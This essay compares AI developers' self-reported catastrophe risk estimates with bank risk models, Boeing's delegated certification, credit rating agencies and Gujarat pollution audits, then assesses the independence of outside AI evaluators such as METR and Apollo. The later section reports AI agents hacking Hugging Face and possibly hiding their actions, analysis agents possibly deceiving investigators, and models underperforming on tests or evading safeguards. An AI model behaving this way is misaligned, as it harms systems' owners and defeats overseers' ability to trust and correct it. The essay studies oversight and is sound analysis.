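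In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) could also compare banks' estimates of default risk with actual defaults. German banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages, as supervisors approved each model. A company could therefore have loans from two banks at once, one whose estimate already determined its capital requirement for the loan and one whose estimate did not. For the same company in the same year, estimates that determined capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

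It is less clear whether the banks underestimated risk deliberately. They charged higher interest on loans under the new rules, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they reported. But they didn't lower their estimate for an existing borrower when its loan switched to the new rules. They underestimated risk more for loans made after the reform than for loans made just before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues liken this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a stake in it. The models seem to have drifted in the banks' favor, which fits motivated reasoning at least as well as lying, although the higher interest rates are hard to explain as an honest mistake.

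Supervisors had to approve these models before banks could use them. But many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters. A supervisor who finds each modelling choice defensible can easily miss that most of them push the risk estimate in the same direction. External reviewers of a developer's safety argument face a similar difficulty.

On the log10 scale, a reduction of 22% to 29% is a bias of only −0.11 to −0.15. If the developer in the invented example had a bias that small, its typical error would be about 0.33, and few outsiders could estimate the risk more accurately. However, the reduction measures only the extra bias that came from linking the estimates to capital. The banks also had years of default records and supervisors who could reject their models. AI developers have neither, so their bias could be considerably larger.

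### The output floor

Regulators responded by limiting how much a bank can gain from a low estimate. Under the output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017 as part of Basel III, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the regulators' standard method. The total that determines how much capital it must hold can't be less than 72.5% of the standard total. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

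The floor works without anyone having to prove that a bank was biased. But it also penalises a bank whose assets really are as safe as it estimates, and a bank can still understate its risk as long as it stays above the floor. The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50% in January 2025, with 72.5% due in 2030, and Britain has scheduled its own phase-in from January 2027. In 2023, US regulators proposed going further by ending the use of banks' own models for credit risk, but they returned to revise the plan after heavy opposition from banks.

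A similar floor for AI would need a standard method of estimating catastrophic risk, which doesn't exist. A regulator could set a cruder floor by assuming a minimum risk for any model above a given capability level, whatever the developer argues. Nuclear regulators have another option, because they maintain their own risk models.

### Boeing employees as the regulator's representatives

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further than the bank regulators and let manufacturers' employees make safety judgements on its behalf. It has delegated work for more than 50 years, partly because its staff is limited and manufacturers know their own products. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives checked designs against FAA requirements. The FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Two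 of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered new flight-control software, MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The most detailed official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. They concluded that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight and that the arrangement created "inherent conflicts of interest".

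Boeing had the information that the FAA needed. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about this evidence, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In 2016, a representative raised concerns only within Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes. The representatives often had no duty to pass such information on. In a company survey that year, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

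Some of the understatement was deliberate. The minutes of a 2013 meeting record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system instead, and an authorised representative agreed.

The FAA was not a reliable check on Boeing even when it reviewed the company's work itself. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. An earlier investigation into a battery fire on a Boeing 787 found that the company's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of such a fire, and that the FAA had missed the omission in its review.

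This doesn't mean delegation is always a mistake. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers were doing much of their own certification. The committee looked only at Boeing's programme, and its report came from one party's staff. In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary recommended that the FAA keep delegation and improve it. Congress also kept it that December, but required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. Aviation gets constant feedback from more than 10 million US flights a year, yet it still took two crashes for the FAA to discover that the assessment of one new system was wrong.

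### Liability, reputation and internal critics

Developers can reply that the threat of lawsuits after a disaster gives them a reason to want accurate estimates, at least in private. This incentive works best for harm that the company could afford to pay for. If a hypothetical company worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners could lose at most a twentieth of that amount. After an existential catastrophe, there might be nobody left to sue. The prospect of a lawsuit may also discourage staff from writing down a high estimate that a court could later read.

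Penalties before a disaster can be too small to matter. In 2015, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 FAA enforcement cases and investigations, most of them about its failure to fix or prevent known problems. It would owe up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Boeing made over $80 billion in gross profit during the period when most of the violations occurred.

Concern for reputation encourages accurate estimates only if people can tell which estimates were accurate. Suppose a developer puts its yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.1% when the true risk is 3%. There is a 97% chance that the year passes without a catastrophe and the developer appears to have been right. Even if 0.1% were correct, it would take about 100 years without a catastrophe before the evidence favoured it over 3% by 20 to 1. In the meantime, customers may well prefer the company that publishes the lower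 figure, and then concern for reputation makes the bias worse.

Internal challenge teams, such as the Stress-Testing Team at Anthropic, are more promising because they can find errors before any harm occurs. They counter motivated reasoning well if the company rewards them for finding faults. They do less about selection, since the company hires them from the same pool as everyone else. A similar check failed at Boeing, where some authorised representatives identified the right problems but their warnings stayed inside the company, even though they were supposed to represent the regulator. An internal team would be a stronger check if it had a duty to report serious disagreements to someone outside. Paying an outside firm to do this might not help much if the firm wants to be hired again.

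### Without a record of catastrophes

Researchers could measure the banks' bias because they could compare each bank's estimates with trading losses, defaults and other banks' estimates for the same borrower. Frontier AI has no record of catastrophes to test an estimate against, so neither developers nor critics can use past outcomes to show whether Anthropic's estimate of "low" risk is too low.

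The incentives also differ. A higher rating in a Risk Report carries no automatic penalty for Anthropic, whereas a higher default probability immediately raises the capital a bank must hold. Anthropic has raised two of its ratings. If a law made the required safeguards depend on the developer's own figure, developers' incentives would be much closer to those of the German banks, and their figures would probably become less reliable.

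Some parts of a risk estimate can be tested without waiting for a catastrophe. A developer could predict how many ways around its safeguards outside testers will find in a month, or how its next model will score on a dangerous-capability test, and publish its predictions alongside the results. Several developers could also estimate the risk from the same openly available model, as the banks did for a shared borrower. If one developer's estimates were consistently lower than the rest, that would be a reason to question its estimates for its own models. A good record on such predictions would be some evidence of sound judgement, but a developer could forecast test scores well and still be badly wrong about how often attackers will try to use its models, or whether its models perform below their true ability when tested.

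## What do credit rating agencies show about assessors paid by those they rate?

A developer whose own risk estimate nobody trusts could hire an outside assessor to make another. Companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds (issuers) have done something similar for about fifty years. They pay credit rating agencies to judge how likely they are to repay, and investors use the published ratings to decide whether to buy.

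Credit ratings are letter grades that run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB, down to the grades for bonds in or near default. Bonds graded BBB- or better count as investment grade. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch base their grades on the probability of default, while Moody's uses expected loss, which also depends on how much investors would get back. Unlike Anthropic's "very low", the letters have numerical default standards behind them, so researchers can check whether an agency keeps to its own scale.

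### Why the agencies began charging issuers

Until about 1970, agencies mostly sold their ratings to investors. *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, a 2022 law article by Bush, explains why they began charging issuers instead. Subscribers could photocopy a rating and pass it on, and other investors could infer it from the bond's price, so agencies couldn't earn enough from subscriptions to rate a growing and more complicated market. Issuers were willing to pay because well-informed investors will pay more for a good bond. Issuers could also give agencies budgets, forecasts and other private information. Before 1970, ratings had been no better than other measures of credit risk, because agencies used the same public information as everyone else.

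A public assessment of AI risk has a similar free-rider problem. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, so few people would pay for it.

The new arrangement gave agencies several reasons to be lenient, and the pressure was greatest for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). In a CDO, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. If the pool is worth $100 million and the top tranche is $70 million, the lower tranches absorb the first $30 million of losses, so the top tranche can be very safe even if the loans are risky. If the bank enlarges the top tranche to $80 million, the lower tranches absorb only the first $20 million. Investors pay more for AAA tranches, so the bank wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible.

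Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how a bank could get the rating it wanted. The prospectus usually made the sale conditional on minimum ratings from named agencies. The bank's staff had free access to the agency's software, so they could often predict the rating and change the deal's design to improve it. If they couldn't agree with the agency about its assumptions, they could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to a competitor. An agency that refused to give way therefore lost most of its income from the deal. It could also lose the bank's future business, and Bush points out that a small number of issuers controlled a large share of this market.

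Agencies also sold advice on how to reach a high rating. A borrower may respond by reducing its risk, but the advice also shows it which risks the agency's model misses. An AI developer able to practise on an assessor's tests could likewise learn which risks those tests miss.

### Shopping among honest assessors

Rating shopping can produce a large bias even if no assessor gives way to pressure. Suppose a developer asks three honest, unbiased assessors for a risk estimate. Their estimates have a spread of 0.5 on the log10 scale, so they typically differ from the truth by a factor of about three. The developer publishes only the lowest estimate.

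If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of three estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the centre. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log10 scale, that is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.42, or a factor of about 2.6. If the true risk is 1% a year, the published estimates will centre on 0.38%.

| Assessors asked | Factor by which the lowest estimate understates the risk | Typical error of the lowest | Typical error of the average |
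|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.16 |

Consulting more assessors makes the result more accurate if the developer publishes all the estimates, but if it publishes only the lowest, the result is less accurate with three assessors than with one.

The damage from shopping depends on how much assessors disagree. The lowest of three estimates would understate the risk by a factor of only 1.2 if the spread were 0.1, but by a factor of 4.8 if it were 0.8, as it was for the invented outsider in the comparison with developers. Shopping is therefore likely to be a bigger problem for AI catastrophe than for company bonds, where assessors have much more evidence.

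None of the assessors here is biased, so punishing biased assessors wouldn't help. It would help to disclose how many assessors the developer asked and which estimate it published. A reader who knew that the developer had asked three assessors and published the lowest estimate could multiply that estimate by 2.6 to correct for this selection. The developer could provide this information by announcing each assessor when it hires them, before anyone knows the result.

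Assessors who know that they are competing may not stay honest, and a second opinion adds little if each is trying to match the other. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* tests this with AAA tranches of CDOs. Tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated AAA by only one of them. If shopping were the only problem, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer, because neither agency had dissented. The agencies had also raised ratings beyond what their models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

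### What changed when S&P charged issuers

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general change in the bond market should have affected both agencies, so it can't easily explain why S&P caught up.

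The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. This lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved about $51,000 a year at the time. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating or probably paid higher fees.

This is good evidence that the payment arrangement affected ratings, but it doesn't show that the new ratings were worse. Moody's ratings, used as the benchmark, could themselves be wrong, and S&P could have been too harsh before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) even reports that agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default after they started charging issuers, relative to agencies that charged investors. Private information could explain both results, if S&P had been cautious about companies it knew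 little about. The concentration in high-fee bonds still looks more like a conflict of interest, though private information may also have helped most with those bonds.

### Adjustments beyond the model

For CDOs, the evidence of inflated ratings is much stronger. Griffin and Tang had data that one of the three big agencies used to rate 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, so they could compare the share of each CDO that qualified for AAA under the agency's own model with the share the agency actually rated AAA.

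The agency's model seems to have been fairly ordinary. Its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of Griffin and Tang's simple simulation. But the model's AAA share had a correlation of only 0.49 with the actual AAA share. The agency's analysts had adjusted the model's result upwards in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share.

Griffin and Tang found that protections that could have justified the adjustments, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, didn't explain them. The best predictor was a poor result from the model. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest results, the model allowed an AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency raised it to 69.4%. In the top fifth, the AAA share was 85.3%, with essentially no adjustment. The adjustments therefore reduced the gap between the two groups from about 43 percentage points to 16,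 which made risky deals look much more like safe ones.

CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades by July 2009. The collapse in house prices doesn't so easily explain why the ratings that departed furthest from the model did worse than the others, though it could have made all ratings from the period look foolish in hindsight. Griffin and Tang reported the same pattern in the version they published in 2012.

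The agency also departed from its own default standards. Of the AAA tranches from January 1997 to March 2007, only 1.4% met its reported standard for AAA, and over 90% met only the standard for AA. If the agency had followed both its model and its standards, these tranches would have averaged BBB. Griffin and Tang estimate that the difference was worth about $86 billion across the sample. They could find this discrepancy because the agency had set numerical default standards for its letter ratings.

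Investors learned of the problem from the downgrades. Bush reports that agencies downgraded 1.2% of structured-finance tranches in 2006 and 7.2% in 2007. According to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), securities backed by home equity loans or first mortgages accounted for 64% of structured-finance downgrades in 2007 and 2008. CDOs backed by other securitised debt caused 42% of the write-downs at financial institutions worldwide. Citigroup had written off $34.1 billion because of these CDOs by October 2008.

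### Does competition help?

Letting more assessors into the market helps only if customers want accuracy, because otherwise a careless assessor won't lose business to a better one. Issuers want high ratings, and investors don't want downgrades of bonds they already own. *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014) recounts a 2007 memo in which Raymond McDaniel, who ran Moody's, suggested that competition might penalise quality.

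In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch, the third major agency in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. As competition from Fitch increased, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less accurately.

Fitch didn't grow at random, which is a problem for this comparison. If it expanded fastest in industries that would have received higher ratings anyway, competition would appear to inflate ratings when it didn't. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relationship between Fitch's market share and ratings. That weakens the finding that competition raised ratings, but it doesn't directly address the finding that ratings predicted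 default less well.

Results for government bonds are also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. On this evidence, competition is not a reliable way to keep assessors honest, but it is less certain to do harm than Becker and Milbourn's result alone would suggest.

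### Better information, despite the conflict

An assessor with a conflict of interest can still be more accurate than one without, if the issuer paying it also gives it access to information. Huang, Kraft and Wang tested this on 177 cases of accounting fraud between 1999 and 2018. S&P, which charges issuers, and Egan-Jones, which charges investors, had both rated all of these companies. S&P took its first negative action an average of 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones did.

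Huang and Wang also measured how much each agency's ratings improved a standard method of detecting fraud. On its own, the method classified only 54% of companies correctly. S&P's negative actions raised correct classifications by 2.5% and reduced both false alarms and missed frauds. Egan-Jones's negative actions raised them by about 1% but slightly increased the number of missed frauds.

These are small improvements, and S&P has far more resources than Egan-Jones, which could account for some of the difference. But Huang and Wang plausibly credit S&P's access to companies. Its analysts sign confidentiality agreements, see private budgets and forecasts, visit sites and meet senior executives. A company committing fraud won't show them the evidence, but they may notice that something is wrong. Choosing between a biased developer and an ignorant outsider involves the same trade-off, but here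 the assessor who knew more seems to have done better.

Charging investors doesn't entirely remove the conflict either, because an investor who already owns a bond would prefer a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which ratings from an investor-paid agency appeared to lean towards its clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. An AI assessor could face similar pressure from donors who strongly believe that AI is dangerous or that it is harmless.

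*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) challenges the view that agencies inflated ratings to win fees. If they had, they should have stopped once there were no fees left to win. Banks issued $509 billion of bonds backed by subprime mortgages in 2006, but almost none after 2007. In July 2008, analysts at the bank UBS identified 257 subprime bonds that they expected to lose all their value, and all 257 eventually did. S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade at the time. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better, because the agency had made money for decades without needing to be good at credit analysis.

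Fees for new subprime bonds were probably not S&P's only reason to hold back, so this isn't a clean test. S&P presumably still wanted to rate other debt from the same banks, and every sharp downgrade was an admission that it had been wrong. UBS's forecasts are also a demanding standard, and Lucas cites some of them to research published under the name Lucas. Even so, the argument points to a harm that people tend to miss. Conflicts of interest can leave an assessor unable to judge risk well, and removing the conflict doesn't restore that ability.

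### Remedies after the crisis

The United States had already tried disclosure. Under a 2006 law, an agency could keep accepting issuers' fees if it disclosed the conflict and had a policy for managing it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the agencies, found in 2008 that some still let analysts take part in fee discussions. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 then required agencies to keep sales staff away from rating decisions. According to Bush, SEC staff still found senior analysts discussing fees with clients in 2015, but the staff only recommended improvements and suspended nobody. Investors also learn very little from a disclosure that the issuer paid when issuers pay for nearly all ratings.

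Liability may have worked better. Dodd–Frank made it easier for the government to penalise agencies and for investors to sue them, and S&P paid $1.5 billion in 2015 to settle a government lawsuit over its pre-crisis ratings. Huang and Wang found that S&P became better at signalling fraud after 2008, while Egan-Jones did not. They attribute the improvement to greater liability, although S&P also had a reputation to repair.

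Congress also considered taking the choice of agency away from issuers. Under the proposed Franken Amendment, a public or non-profit board would randomly assign an agency to each new structured product. Issuers would still pay, but the board would set the fee and compare agencies' ratings with later defaults. Dodd–Frank required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system. By 2022, when Bush was writing, the SEC had not set one up. Critics had argued that random assignment would weaken competition and that the board might favour the three largest agencies.

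The European Union still let issuers choose their rating agency, but it limited ownership of shares in agencies, required issuers to change agencies periodically for some products, and required two ratings for structured products. Bush considers this more effective than the American approach, mainly because of how the rules are designed. The evidence from CDOs with two AAA ratings casts doubt on whether the second rating will help much.

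Regulators also reduced their reliance on ratings. When a high rating lowers the capital that a bank or insurer must hold, the investor wants an inflated rating as much as the issuer does. Lucas reports that US bank regulators no longer use ratings to set capital requirements. A law that relaxed a developer's obligations in return for a good outside assessment would create the same pressure on AI assessors.

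### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Random assignment has been properly tested, though in a very different industry. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories, most of them in textiles (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

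The system already had safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could lose their certificate for false reports, and could audit the same factory for only three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly chose about half the factories for a new system, which made four changes:

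- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of payment from the factory.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

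Re-checks at factories under the old system showed that the auditors' reports were badly inaccurate. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an important air pollutant, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of factories just below the limit, in a range where the re-checks found only 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

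The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where they were randomly assigned and received fixed pay. This suggests that the incentives reduced false reporting, rather than the new system attracting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. When Duflo and colleagues capped a few extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Better reports could change the factories' behaviour because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories.

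Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, for example, a factory could bribe its randomly assigned auditor. Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in January 2015, according to *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*, an account by 3ie, which supported the study.

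### From bonds and factories to AI

Much of this could work for AI. A public body could assign assessors and pay them from a levy on developers, so that no developer could choose a lenient assessor or withhold its fee. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories, whereas there are only a few frontier developers and not many qualified assessors. An assessor who upset one developer could therefore lose a large share of its work, which strengthens the case for central assignment. However, random assignment would change less with so few assessors to choose from.

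Gujarat's re-checks, in which a second team could measure the same chimney, are harder to copy. With bonds, investors can check ratings by waiting for defaults. If an agency says that each of 5,000 bonds has a 1% chance of defaulting this year, about 50 should default. If the true chance is 2.6%, about 130 will, far more than bad luck would usually explain. Defaults cluster in recessions, so a fair test would cover several years. Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) uses ten-year default rates to argue that higher ratings still meant fewer defaults, even for mortgage securities and CDOs issued before the crisis. Those ratings could rank bonds in roughly the right order and still be far too high, and researchers can use the default data to check both.

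AI catastrophe has no such record, so random re-checks could cover only part of an assessor's work. A second team can re-run a capability evaluation or try again to break a model's safeguards, but it couldn't check the final step from those results to a probability of catastrophe. The CDO ratings suggest that inflation could enter at that step, because the agency's model was reasonable and most of the inflation came from the judgement that analysts added afterwards.

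## How independent are today's outside assessors of AI developers?

METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses, so it avoids the rating agencies' main conflict of interest. If a bond issuer won't cooperate, a rating agency can still judge the bond from public accounts. Outsiders can also evaluate public AI models without the developer's help, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations of Chinese models that METR ran this way. But outsiders need the developer's permission to examine unreleased models, training data and internal incidents.

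### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI requested one of these, which asked whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded the questions that matter most for the risk of a repeat: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it fitted a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes would help.

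The original plan was for two days on site. On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back for a third visit and supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, it would have relied on about a fifth of these records, chosen by the company under investigation. It would also have contained at least one basic mistake. The team had assumed that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, meant a stage of a project. It learned only on the last visit that this was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the activity.

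The team never had access to the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. The team could request data from OpenAI's systems but couldn't search them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running every model involved and searching the training data for similar incidents.

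The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues write that the agents made errors the team didn't notice for some time, and that the team can't rule out deliberate deception. An assessor can therefore depend on a developer for its tools as well as its evidence.

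OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed the team to publish 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the team's private report to OpenAI had over 100. The published version opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Three people working for six days still established much about the incident for which the public would otherwise have had to rely on OpenAI.

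### Anthropic's three levels of access

The obvious remedy for short visits is to embed assessors for longer, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what assessors publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

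Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access for outside assessors, which Anthropic announced on 15 October. Assessors at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Those at the top level, so far only METR, have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

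Six METR staff now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). This is a clear improvement on METR's review of the February risk report, over which Anthropic held a general veto.

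Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture could matter a good deal, because Anthropic's misalignment case depends on its models lacking strong covert capabilities, and a design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would weaken that case. Anthropic fears leaks because METR also works with its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, but only after internal approval. Legal privilege could also hide important information if a company investigated an incident through its lawyers.

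Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't send its examiners away. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement, although doing so would attract attention.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. Starting a newer partner on tighter terms is reasonable, but SecureBio is now writing about a company that will soon decide whether to relax those terms.

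### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study the safety or inner workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards), and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could work against their developers' intentions without the safeguards detecting it. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

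Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and many safety researchers complained that the assessors were given much less. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees who had something awkward to report.

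Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. He knew the subject well from that role, but he also had a grievance, because OpenAI had since fired him. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

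OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging safety claims. Her point has some merit, because METR will be able to sample from checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training), which may reveal more about misalignment than staff messages would. But the fact that the assessors' brief is narrow and technical doesn't explain why OpenAI needs to approve who talks to them.

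Another compromise is that Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system failed for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but readers might not be able to tell whether the missing fact was trivial or alarming.

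### Comparing the assessors

The table compares the arrangements on the five parts of independence, using public accounts from October and November 2026. "Not stated" means those accounts don't give the term.

| Assessor and developer | Who pays | Who chose the assessor | What it sees | Control over publication | Who sets the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Donors; developers give free use of models | Anthropic | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three exclusions | No veto; redactions in fixed categories | METR |
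| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not stated | Anthropic | Limited; details not stated | Anthropic must approve | Narrow scope: one chapter of Anthropic's risk report |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Fee not stated; large joint investment | Anthropic | Not settled in October | Not settled in October | Broad areas announced; details not stated |
| METR at OpenAI | Donors; developers give free use of models | OpenAI | Checkpoints, records and monitoring data from one training run | OpenAI redacts confidential information | Agreed topic; METR sets priorities within it |
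| Apollo at OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI | Selected models, data and monitoring systems; approved staff | OpenAI redacts confidential information; limits on using staff remarks | Four agreed claims about covert behaviour |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | OpenAI redacts confidential information | Not stated |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI | "Deep access" to models and systems | OpenAI redacts confidential information | Mainly the needs of OpenAI's researchers |

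The developer chose the assessor in every case. Both companies named their assessors before there were any results, which makes rating shopping harder. But because no central body assigns assessors, the companies could still choose ones they expect to be lenient.

Accenture has the most obvious commercial conflict. Its AI business, Faculty, is due to test Anthropic's models and assess whether they behave as intended. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Anthropic's conditions for outside assessors include financial and operational independence from the company. It's hard to see how a partner in a project that large meets those conditions, even if the evaluation team works separately.

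### Proposed standards

More than 100 people initially signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September with five conditions:

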